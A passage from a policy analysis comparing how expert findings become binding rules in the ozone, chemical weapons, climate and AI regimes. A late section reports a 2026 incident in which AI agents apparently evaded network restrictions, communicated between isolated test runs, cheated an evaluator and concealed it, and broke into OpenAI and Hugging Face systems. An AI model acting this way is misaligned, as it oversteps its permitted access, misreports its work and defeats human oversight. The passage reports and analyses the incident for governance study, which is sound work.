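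- a member may keep something confidential, such as a trade secret, but must say so and then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics;
- a member with a conflict may have to leave the decision, or the discussion as well, but may still answer questions if the others ask.

Under the rules, a strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict of interest. Members are expected to have different views and employers, and the panel only has to balance them as far as possible. If discussion doesn't settle a dispute, TEAP can exclude one of its members from a piece of work only if three-quarters of the other members vote to do so. One hostile colleague therefore can't force an exclusion, which would answer Russia's worry about groundless accusations in the biological weapons talks.

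It also makes the rules rather lenient. Members judge people they have worked with for years, disclosure depends on members' honesty, and meetings are closed, so outsiders can't check whether someone who should have left the room actually left. On balance, the arrangement still seems right for TEAP, because its questions are mostly about whether things work, and rivals and later experience can expose wrong answers. The rules offer less protection where all the companies in a field would benefit from the same mistake.

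### How an adjustment becomes binding

Paragraph 9 of Article 2 lets the parties change the limits on a substance that the treaty already lists. They can reduce the permitted amounts, bring forward a phase-out date or revise the figures for how much damage each substance does. The article ties these decisions to the panels, because the parties are to take them on the basis of their Article 6 assessments. The procedure runs as follows:

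1. Any party may propose an adjustment. The secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. The adjustment passes if two-thirds of the parties present and voting support it, and if this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
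4. The UN, as the treaty's depositary, notifies all parties. The adjustment takes effect six months after the notice goes out, unless the decision sets another date, and it binds everyone, including any party that voted against it.

The parties have never needed the vote, but it probably still matters, because a government that threatens to block consensus knows that the others can vote instead. Delegates in the biological weapons talks do not have that option.

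The two majorities in the third step replaced an earlier test. Under the 1987 treaty, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat. A few rich countries used most of the CFCs, so they could block any adjustment. The parties adopted the present test, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, in a 1990 amendment. Since then, neither rich nor poor countries have been able to impose limits on the other group by outvoting it. Developing countries, whose use of these chemicals was expected to grow, had good reason to want this protection before joining a treaty that could tighten its limits without their parliaments' approval.

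### The same meeting, two speeds

The parties used both procedures at their London meeting in June 1990. They set the new phase-out date for CFCs by adjustment, with more time for developing countries. They also wanted to control chemicals that were not yet on the lists, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. An adjustment can't add a substance, so these required an amendment, which the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* sets out in full.

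| Change | Adopted | In force | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustment | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | All parties |
| London Amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | Parties that ratify it |
| Copenhagen adjustment | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | All parties |
| Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | Parties that ratify it |

The adjustment took eight months to become law and the amendment took 25, although the same delegates had agreed to both on the same day. Two years later, in Copenhagen, the parties brought the phase-out of CFCs forward again, to 1996 for developed countries. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that this adjustment, too, was binding on all parties. It took ten months to become law, rather than six, because the six-month period starts only when the depositary sends out its notice.

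The Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to HFCs after seven years of negotiations, which the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) recounts. The parties had never before used an ozone treaty to control chemicals that don't themselves destroy ozone. Their legal justification was a duty in the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, to protect health and the environment from adverse effects. The practical argument was that the parties had created much of the demand for HFCs by banning the chemicals that HFCs replaced. The treaty's limits on production and consumption also suited manufactured gases like HFCs better than the climate treaties' targets for total emissions did.

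The amendment needed 20 ratifications to take effect, and it had them more than a year before it took effect in January 2019. An adjustment would have bound all 198 parties at once, but in October 2026, ten years after the Kigali meeting, only 175 had ratified the amendment, and the other 23 were still not bound by its limits.

Legally binding cuts can also take decades to phase in. Most developed countries had to start reducing HFCs in 2019, and most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024. A smaller group of developing countries, mainly with hot climates, has until 2028 to do so. The final step for the main group of developing countries, an 80 per cent cut, comes in 2045. World production and consumption of HFCs nevertheless peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. According to the secretariat's briefing, the cuts are expected to avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

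Adding a substance by amendment is slow because states are accepting a new subject, but once it is listed, the parties can tighten its limits by adjustment as substitutes improve. They did this in 2007 with HCFCs, an earlier set of CFC replacements that the Copenhagen meeting had added. They brought the phase-out forward by ten years, to 2020 in developed countries and 2030 in developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. The adjustment was in force within eight months. However, an adjustment to rules that came from an amendment doesn't bind a party that never ratified the amendment, so "all parties" means all parties that have accepted control of that substance.

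### The CFC-11 emissions that nobody reported

The rule against CFC-11, a gas manufacturers had used to blow insulating foam, was strict enough. The parties had banned production for such uses worldwide by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators would still leak some of the gas, but the amount ought to shrink each year.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but since 2012 only about half as fast as in the previous decade. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year. Leaks from old products could not easily explain a rise. A growing difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres, together with traces of other industrial gases in the same air, pointed to new emissions from eastern Asia.

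Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 in foam. It was apparently cheaper than the legal alternatives, and it was easy to buy.

At their next annual meeting, in Quito in November 2018, the parties asked the science panel to report on the emissions and TEAP to report on their possible sources. TEAP's task force delivered a first report in May 2019 and a final one that September. After considering various sources, including old stocks, the task force found that the most likely explanation was a return to using CFC-11 in foam, with newly produced gas.

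Meanwhile Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues had used stations in South Korea and Japan to look for the source. They reported in *Nature* in May 2019 that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. At their November 2019 meeting in Rome, the parties adopted a second decision, on illegal production and trade and on gaps in atmospheric monitoring.

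By then emissions were already falling. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008 to 2012 level. A companion study found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their earlier level. The Chinese government had inspected foam companies and acted against some that were breaking the law.

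The drop began before either panel had finished its work, and the parties imposed no penalty. Its exact cause is hard to show, but most plausibly, public measurements embarrassed a government into enforcing its own law, which it had the means to do. The panels then helped by ruling out innocent explanations, which made wrongdoing harder to deny.

The emissions had been rising for about five years before the first paper reported them. Scientists could trace part of the rise to two provinces because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. They were less sure where the rest came from, and an illegal factory in a region without stations might have been much harder to find.

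### HFC-23 and the meeting of November 2026

The parties now have a similar gap with HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22. Each tonne of the gas warms the planet as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. At the 2024 meeting, updated research by the science panel and TEAP showed that countries' reported HFC-23 emissions didn't match estimates based on air measurements, according to IISD, a research institute that follows these talks. The debate over this mismatch was among the most heated of the meeting.

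The parties asked the countries that make HCFC-22 to explain how they estimate their emissions, and asked the panels for an update. The gap was still there when they met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. They encouraged one another to voluntarily share emissions data derived from air measurements, and asked the science panel for further analysis. This response seems too weak after two years. HFC-23 is a harder case in one respect, because the factories that produce it may be operating legally. Inspectors have to work out whether a plant is destroying as much of the gas as it reports, rather than just look for a banned product.

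More monitoring stations would help, and the parties have been discussing them for years. In 2022 they adopted a decision on identifying gaps in coverage, according to IISD. By July 2026 an advisory committee had picked out ten regions and locations that needed stations and was checking whether five of them were suitable. The Ozone Secretariat was building an online tool for estimating costs, and the Multilateral Fund had opened a budget line, according to the secretariat's note to the parties that August.

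The Kigali meeting still ended without a decision on the stations. Delegates agreed that the issue was important but not on how the arrangements would work in host countries. They had also discussed who would own the data and who would be liable. A country that accepts a station may be helping to collect evidence against its own industry or its neighbour's, which could explain some of the caution. Delegates also failed to agree on a text for two proposals on illegal trade, one from the African countries and one from a group that included Canada and the European Union, and will return to them next year.

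The meeting still adopted 22 decisions, some of which trim the advisory system to save money. TEAP will present its next progress report online, and the 2027 working group will meet for four days instead of five as a trial. The parties had decided in 2025 that it was not the right time to reorganise TEAP, but in Kigali they agreed to restructure its committee on medical and chemical uses and to hold some technical meetings in person less often. The committees on foams and methyl bromide will now report every two years, unless the parties need something sooner.

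## How fast each body's findings become rules, and why

The ozone parties put the phase-out of CFCs into law eight months after agreeing to it. But two years after they learned of the gap in HFC-23 reporting, they had agreed only to share data voluntarily. The chemical weapons regime's speed varies just as much, so individual cases are more useful than each regime's average speed for understanding what makes the process fast or slow.

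### Nine cases

The count for each case starts, where possible, with the first public event or measurement that outside experts could check. For Novichok agents, that is the Salisbury attack. For CFCs, it is the British Antarctic Survey's 1985 report of a hole in the ozone layer, which UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* lists along with the treaty panels' first reports in 1989. The IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming had no such starting point, so its count starts with the parties' request. In other cases, the evidence built up over many years and any starting date would be arbitrary. The three measures are in months. Where the records give only a year, the count starts in the middle of that year and may be off by several months.

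| Case | Evidence | Finding | Decision | In force | Assessment time | Decision time | Entry time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: Novichok agents | 4 March 2018 | 3 July 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Chemical weapons: knock-out drugs as aerosols | Gradual | 2003 | December 2021 | On adoption | – | 221 | 0 |
| Chemical weapons: biological processes as "synthesis" | Gradual | 1999 | None by June 2019 | No rule | – | 239 by June 2019 | – |
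| Biological weapons: AI-designed viruses | By August 2026 | None | None | No rule | – | – | – |
| Climate: methane value of 28 | Gradual | September 2013 | December 2018 | End of 2024 | – | 63 | 72 |
| Climate: cuts needed for 1.5°C | December 2015 (request) | October 2018 | November 2021 | No binding limit | 34 | 37 | – |
| Climate: cuts in the first global stocktake | Gradual | March 2023 | December 2023 | No binding limit | – | 9 | – |
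| Ozone: CFC phase-out by 2000 | 1985 | 1989 | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| Ozone: illegal CFC-11 | May 2018 | September 2019 | November 2019 | No new rule | 16 | 2 | – |

Only three of the nine cases ended with a new limit, list entry or required value. The Novichok listing took 27 months and the CFC limits took 68. The methane value took 135 months, counting only from the finding. The longest step was different each time, so no single reform would have sped up all three. The chemical weapons parties spent most of their 27 months deciding, the ozone regime spent most of its 68 on assessment, and the climate parties' longest delay was between making their decision and putting it into effect.

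The parties did not need a new rule for CFC-11 because they had already banned its production for such uses. The biological weapons row is nearly empty because the Biological Weapons Convention has no body to make findings and no annex to add them to.

### When the Novichok clock starts

The total is 27 months only if the count starts with the attack. Vil Mirzayanov had published structures for the agents in his memoir about nine years earlier. Costanzi and Koblentz give the year as 2009 in their text and 2008 in their notes. Counting from 1 January 2009 raises the assessment time from 4 months to 114 and the total to 137. By that count, listing the Novichoks took about as long as updating the methane value.

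Western governments already knew of the Soviet programme and could have started even earlier. The convention opened for signature in 1993, about 27 years before the listing took effect. Counting the delay from the Soviet chemistry papers of the 1960s and 1970s would be a mistake, because the chemicals in them appear to belong to the group that Russia dropped from its proposal in 2019. The papers therefore weren't evidence about the agents that the parties listed.

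Counting from 2018 shows how the parties responded to proof, while counting from 2009 shows how they responded to a warning. A treaty meant to prevent attacks should respond reasonably well to both, but the warning was a poor basis for a legal list. Kelle found almost no experimental data on such structures from before the attack, apart from the old Russian work and a 2016 paper from one of the OPCW's designated laboratories. As late as 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz wrote that recent computer studies did not agree with the very high toxicity Mirzayanov had reported.

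The ozone timeline is also longer when counted from the 1974 paper in which Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs were harming the ozone layer. The London phase-out became law almost 17 years later.

### Calendars, requests and votes

Expert reports written on request aren't reliably faster than scheduled ones. The OPCW's board answered the Director-General in nine weeks, the ozone treaty's technology panel took ten months to produce its final report on CFC-11, and the IPCC took 34 months to report on 1.5°C of warming. The timing of the next meeting with the power to act matters more. The ozone panels published their first scheduled reports in 1989. The parties met in London in June 1990 and based their CFC decision expressly on those assessments, according to the text in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone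 Layer* (1990).

A schedule ensures that someone reviews the science even when nobody is worried, but the review may not find anything. The OPCW board examined Novichoks for a scheduled report in 2011 and 2012 and could reach no conclusion. A schedule can also fix the questions too far ahead. In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) compared 20 science review bodies for UNIDIR and interviewed 19 experts. Interviewees warned that subjects become hard to add or remove when governments negotiate an agenda in advance.

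Some bodies avoid this by letting questions come from both sides. In the European Union's Scientific Advice Mechanism, either the managers or the seven chief advisers can suggest a topic. The advisers meet five or six times a year and hold extra meetings for urgent questions. The OPCW board has often proposed topics that temporary working groups then took up. A mixed system guards against both an outdated agenda and questions nobody thinks to ask, though none of the nine cases shows that it is faster.

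Voting rules explain less than one might expect. The parties adopted both Novichok proposals by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), although Kelle describes them as politically gridlocked over Syria at the time. They could have fallen back on a two-thirds majority, as the ozone parties can, whereas the climate conference has never agreed on a voting rule. This fits the idea that the threat of a vote helps parties agree even when nobody calls one.

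But the chemical weapons parties had the same voting rule throughout the 18 years they spent on knock-out drugs and the 20 they spent on "synthesis". A vote happens only if a majority wants one, and for a long time most parties evidently preferred to continue discussions.

Reaching consensus among the experts themselves seems to cause little delay. Most of the bodies that Revill and colleagues examined work by consensus and generally reach it, even on divisive subjects. Sometimes the chair has to adjust the wording or send members back to the data.

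### Annexes, evidence, costs and shocks

The explanation that best fits these cases is that findings become rules faster when the parties already have a way to change technical details without ratification. The parties used such a procedure to make all three of the new rules. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such procedure, and the Paris Agreement has no list of national limits that one could change.

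The ozone treaty offers a cleaner test because its parties can change it in two ways, by adjustment or by amendment. In UNEP's timeline, the adjustments agreed in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 2007 and 2018 all took effect the following year. The five amendments, adopted between 1990 and 2016, took effect two or three years after adoption. The parties adopted the fourth amendment in 1999, but they had not all ratified the first four until 2014. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* also lists changes from 1995 and 1997 to groups of chemicals that the early amendments had brought under control, so the parties needed only one amendment for each group.

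However, an easy procedure does not produce rules quickly if the parties are in no hurry. Climate negotiators could change the methane value by an ordinary decision of their conference, yet this change took the longest of the three new rules in the table.

Independent measurements mainly shorten the time an assessment takes. Laboratory results from Salisbury let the OPCW board go further in four months than it had in its 2012 report, and air samples similarly sped up the assessment of CFC-11. Yet climate scientists have more measurements than anyone else in the table, and their findings on emissions led to no binding limits. Good data can establish what is happening, but binding limits also require governments to be willing to pay to stop it.

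The economic cost of acting could explain the differences in speed nearly as well as procedure does. Novichok agents had no commercial use, so no industry lost anything when the parties listed them. By 1990 many users of CFCs could see how to replace them. But a broad reading of "synthesis" would burden some countries' industries, and a 43 per cent cut in emissions would affect almost every part of an economy.

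Shocks get attention. In the nine years after Mirzayanov's book, nobody managed to get the chemical lists changed, but a month after the Salisbury poisoning, Guatemala asked about changing them. The table exaggerates the effect of shocks, though, because two of its time spans start at a shock and leave out the years of inattention before it.

A shock also does little where the parties have no quick procedure. The Biological Weapons Convention's parties met in 2022 during a pandemic that had killed millions of people, and the only step they agreed to take on science was to negotiate over an advisory body. The pandemic wasn't a weapons attack, so it is a weaker test. Argentina had proposed periodic evaluations of science in 1980. The Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986, and the European Union proposed an advisory panel in 2001. The cost is too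 small to justify the delay. Revill and colleagues estimated that a board of 25, meeting once a year in Geneva and otherwise online, would cost about $330,000 a year, of which many parties would each pay less than $100.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Researchers who study scientific assessments have mostly asked what makes them influential, which isn't quite the same as what makes them fast. David Cash and colleagues gave the best-known answer in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003). They argued that people act on scientific advice when they see it as having three qualities:

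- salience, meaning that it answers a question they actually face, in time to be useful;
- credibility, meaning that the evidence and reasoning are sound;
- legitimacy, meaning that the process was fair and took account of different interests and values.

Efforts to improve one quality can damage another. The IPCC's line-by-line approval adds legitimacy by giving governments a stake in the science, but it takes time, and a report that misses the 2028 stocktake will be less salient. Revill and colleagues cite research that found a similar conflict over membership of the World Health Organization's advisory committees. Very technical fields have few experts, and a committee that puts geographical balance first may have to do without some of them. Governments want both expertise and geographical balance. In the UNIDIR survey of the biological weapons parties, 39 of 41 respondents rated technical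 expertise important or essential when choosing experts, and 37 of 40 said the same of geographical representation.

The framework helps explain the OPCW board's 2012 report on Novichoks. The board protected its credibility by refusing to guess, but it gave the parties nothing to act on. Salience was a wider problem for the board. Tang and Curty, its chair and vice-chair in 2019, searched the 73 papers available from the 2018 review conference for the words "science" and "scientific". They found them in only 35, although the board had spent five years preparing its report for that conference.

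The ozone treaty's technology panel does well on all three because its answers are timely, its members know the industries, and it balances richer and poorer countries. Its closed meetings weaken its legitimacy, but the parties seem to accept them.

Salience also depends on the reader. In the UNIDIR survey, 16 of 17 respondents from the non-aligned group, mostly developing countries, thought a biological weapons science body should cover international cooperation, compared with 7 of 16 from the Western group. A body that reported only on new threats would suit the Western group better, which helps explain why negotiators keep tying the science mechanism to the one on cooperation. The survey is only a rough guide, because 42 of 183 parties replied and, according to the study, they aren't statistically representative.

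Salience, credibility and legitimacy don't explain which findings become law. The 1.5°C report had about as much of all three as a climate assessment can have, since the parties had asked for it and governments had approved its summary, but no binding limit followed. More legitimacy wouldn't have settled the dispute over "synthesis" either, because that dispute was about the treaty's wording. Revill and colleagues quote a 2001 description of the OPCW board as "a 'dumping ground' for awkward ostensibly technical issues". If diplomats send scientists a question because they would rather not answer it themselves, a good answer is unlikely to speed up rulemaking.

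### The objection that ozone was easy

The ozone regime has the best record in the table, but sceptics say its procedure explains little of this. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could hope to sell the replacements. Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States expected the ozone treaty's benefits to far exceed its costs and would have gained even by acting alone, whereas the Kyoto Protocol on climate looked like a bad bargain for the country.

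Some later steps were also easy, at least for the leading countries. EFCTC, a European fluorocarbon industry group, commented that the faster phase-out of HCFCs agreed in 2007 would hardly affect the EU, which already had stricter rules. On this view, adjustments only formalize what governments were already prepared to do, and the same procedure would achieve very little in the climate talks.

HFCs are the best evidence that the speed of rule-making depends a good deal on how hard a substance is to give up. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had the same panels and annual meetings as for earlier chemicals, but HFCs were harder to give up, especially for hot countries with a growing need for cooling. According to UNEP, the parties talked for six years before they agreed in 2015 on even a path towards an amendment.

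The objection is weaker on substitutes, because many of them were not ready when the parties began. According to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, an archived American government page, the original target for developed countries was to halve their CFC use from the 1986 level by 1998. Governments would probably have agreed to deeper cuts if replacements for everything had been available in 1987. Each deadline gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, and the panels' industry experts helped find further cuts, so the treaty helped make the problem easy.

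When the London meeting ended, the hard bargaining was over for both the ozone adjustment and the amendment, but the amendment took 17 months longer to become law. The ease of the ozone problem can't explain that gap either. The adjustment procedure seems to have saved a year or two on each change and to have bound every party that had accepted control of the chemical, but the parties were willing to make the changes mostly for other reasons.

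### How much four regimes can settle

Four regimes are too few to separate six explanations. Ozone had nearly every advantage at once, including a quick procedure, yearly meetings, good measurements and affordable substitutes, so comparing it with climate can't show which of these mattered most. The nine cases also aren't a random sample, because they are all well documented, and questions that never reached an agenda leave hardly any records.

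Comparisons within a single regime are more trustworthy, because most other things stay the same. The OPCW's members listed the Novichoks in about two years but spent twenty years failing to agree on "synthesis", under the same board and voting rules. With the Novichoks, a state had made a formal proposal that triggered deadlines, and no industry stood to lose. This contrast and the gap between ozone adjustments and amendments are fairly strong evidence that findings become binding quickly only if the parties have set up a procedure beforehand and have little to lose from the change. The evidence on voting is much weaker. The ozone parties have never had to use their majority rule on an adjustment, so nobody knows whether a government that lost such a vote would comply or leave the treaty.

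## The bodies that assess AI now and the rules they can affect

The ozone parties agreed on a treaty and set up their expert panels two years later. With AI, governments have started with scientific assessment. The two international bodies that assess the science have both published findings within two or three months of the latest evidence, but neither reports to the parties of a treaty. A finding about frontier AI can lead to a binding rule mainly through European Union law and, less directly, through the laws of two American states.

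### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of advanced AI and commissioned a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired the work since. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), came out in January 2025. The second followed on 3 February 2026, in time for that month's AI summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

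More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The full draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The report used evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old at publication. The equivalent gap was six months for the IPCC's 2021 report and about four months for the ozone scientists' latest summary.

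The report is quick partly because no government can hold up a sentence, as one can at the IPCC. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, and the governments' nominees only advise him. But governments haven't agreed to the findings, so his team can't hold them to what the report says, as IPCC authors can. The report's standing also depends heavily on Bengio's judgement and reputation.

Twenty-nine countries nominated advisers, including China, India, Britain, France and Germany. The United States is not on the list, although American researchers and companies took part.

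The report assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them, but makes no policy recommendations. Unlike the first edition, the second leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects and concentrates on risks that arise with the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel.

Even with a two-month gap, a yearly report is out of date for much of the year. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A figure that triples in a year will badly mislead someone who reads it ten months later. The team therefore published two shorter "Key Updates" between the full editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), came out in October 2025 and covered capabilities.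 In it, Bengio wrote that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. The second came out a month later and covered safeguards and risk management.

### The UN panel

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The same resolution, 79/325, set up a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Panel presents its report. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) give the Panel these rules:

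- It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
- The Secretary-General recommends a list of members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them.
- It reviews existing research and publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus briefs on single topics when it sees a need.
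- It does not cover military uses of AI.

Members must also disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated and while they serve. Russia has resisted a milder rule in the biological weapons talks, but it let the Assembly adopt this one without a vote.

The resolution is much vaguer about how the Panel should work. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a loose text that did not specify how the Panel should settle its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of member governments decides such matters.

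The negotiators also disagreed about the Panel's independence. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Negotiators widely agreed that the Panel should keep its distance from technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. Keeping that distance makes assessment harder, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and the Panel can't draw on industry experts as freely as the ozone treaty's technology panel does.

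The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, 17 weeks later. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Its main warning is that current safeguards can't keep up with what AI systems can do. According to Allwork.Space, the report estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. The Panel will publish its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If the estimate holds, AI will by then handle tasks roughly three to six times as complex as in July 2026.

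That report will be the Panel's first comprehensive one, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). It could also be one of its last, because the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate during the session that opens in September 2027. In that session, the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first called for the Panel. The resolution gave the Panel no budget of its own, so the Panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

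Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, so he helps lead both international assessments. Both have warned that clear evidence of a risk may arrive too late for governments to act on it, but their agreement would be more persuasive if they did not share a leader.

### A brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, shows how fast an international body can respond to a single event. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the brief, the agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts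 of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

The Panel published the brief on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the activity ended in July. On 18 August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported newly revealed details of how the agents had worked together before the attack. The Panel had about five weeks to take this newer evidence into account. The OPCW's board took nine weeks over its advice on new nerve agents in 2018, so the Panel's pace was fast but not unprecedented.

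The Panel saved time by relying on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR (an American non-profit that evaluates AI models) and wider research, rather than investigating the incident itself. It also released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and will post later versions in the same place. No government had to approve the text, and the UN does not review the Panel's findings. Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Less scrutiny seems acceptable for an urgent subject, provided readers know about it and the Panel publishes corrections.

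The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that this incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to humans losing control of an AI system. The system had a goal its makers didn't intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it do so. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. Better network security might not be enough then, because a more capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them.

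The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it made no recommendations. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders examine them, and left the choice to governments. It also observed that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which supports having an international body.

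In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of AI training. They argue that the brief plays down corporate liability, a well-tried remedy, and makes the problem look like a technical mystery. They also question why the Panel chose this incident first and criticise the Panel for being opaque.

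They have a point about emphasis, since the Panel's summary names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson but mostly discusses the agents' goals. Both explanations can still be true. A company can be careless in containing a system that also behaves in ways nobody intended, and a court could hold it liable for both. The complaint about opacity is harder to answer, because governments left the Panel's working methods undefined. The Panel could fix this by publishing how it chooses topics, handles disagreement and decides that a text is ready.

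Nobody had a duty to act on the brief. Its release coincided with the annual gathering of world leaders in New York, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The Council can bind every member of the UN, but the United States and China are among the five countries that can veto its decisions. The Panel's assessment time was two to three months, but its decision time has no end point because there was no body of parties to make a decision.

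### What the Geneva Dialogue did with the Panel's report

Governments had five days to read the preliminary report before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. The programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled one hour for the Panel's presentation, between the opening ceremony and the ministers' session. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) mentioned the report only in its last paragraph.

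The meeting took no decision on the findings and was not designed to. Under the resolution, participants in the Dialogue discuss cooperation and share experience, and its two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. According to CADE, the summary stresses skills and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. These subjects matter more to most of the 163 delegations than the behaviour of unreleased models at a few American companies.

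In 2027 the co-chairs of the New York Dialogue are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. Any understandings governments reach would be non-binding political statements.

### The United States and China

The United States let the UN General Assembly adopt resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025, according to the Assembly's record. Less than six months later, it opposed the Panel's list of members. The Inquirer reports that its delegate told the Assembly that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the UN had not been open about how it chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed them anyway in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with China voting in favour.

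The Panel has no authority over AI, and no one could cede any to it. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what such a body might lead to. The IPCC's first report, for example, helped lead to a climate treaty. In Geneva the American speaker, Katy Strickland, emphasised the benefits of widespread AI adoption, according to notes by G20 Interfaith (2026).

China has been friendlier to the UN's work but has given little sign of wanting the Panel to examine frontier models closely. *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records a speech in Geneva on unequal access to AI. China is also promoting its own organisation. In July, the chair's statement at its annual AI conference backed an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's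 statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The statement also called for stronger safeguards on frontier models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is named for the contrast between the two countries.

American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so a finding would have little effect on those companies if both governments ignored it. The ozone treaty would have had the same problem if the main CFC-producing countries had stayed out.

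### Government AI institutes

Several governments have institutes that run their own tests on AI models. Britain and the United States set up the first ones after the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

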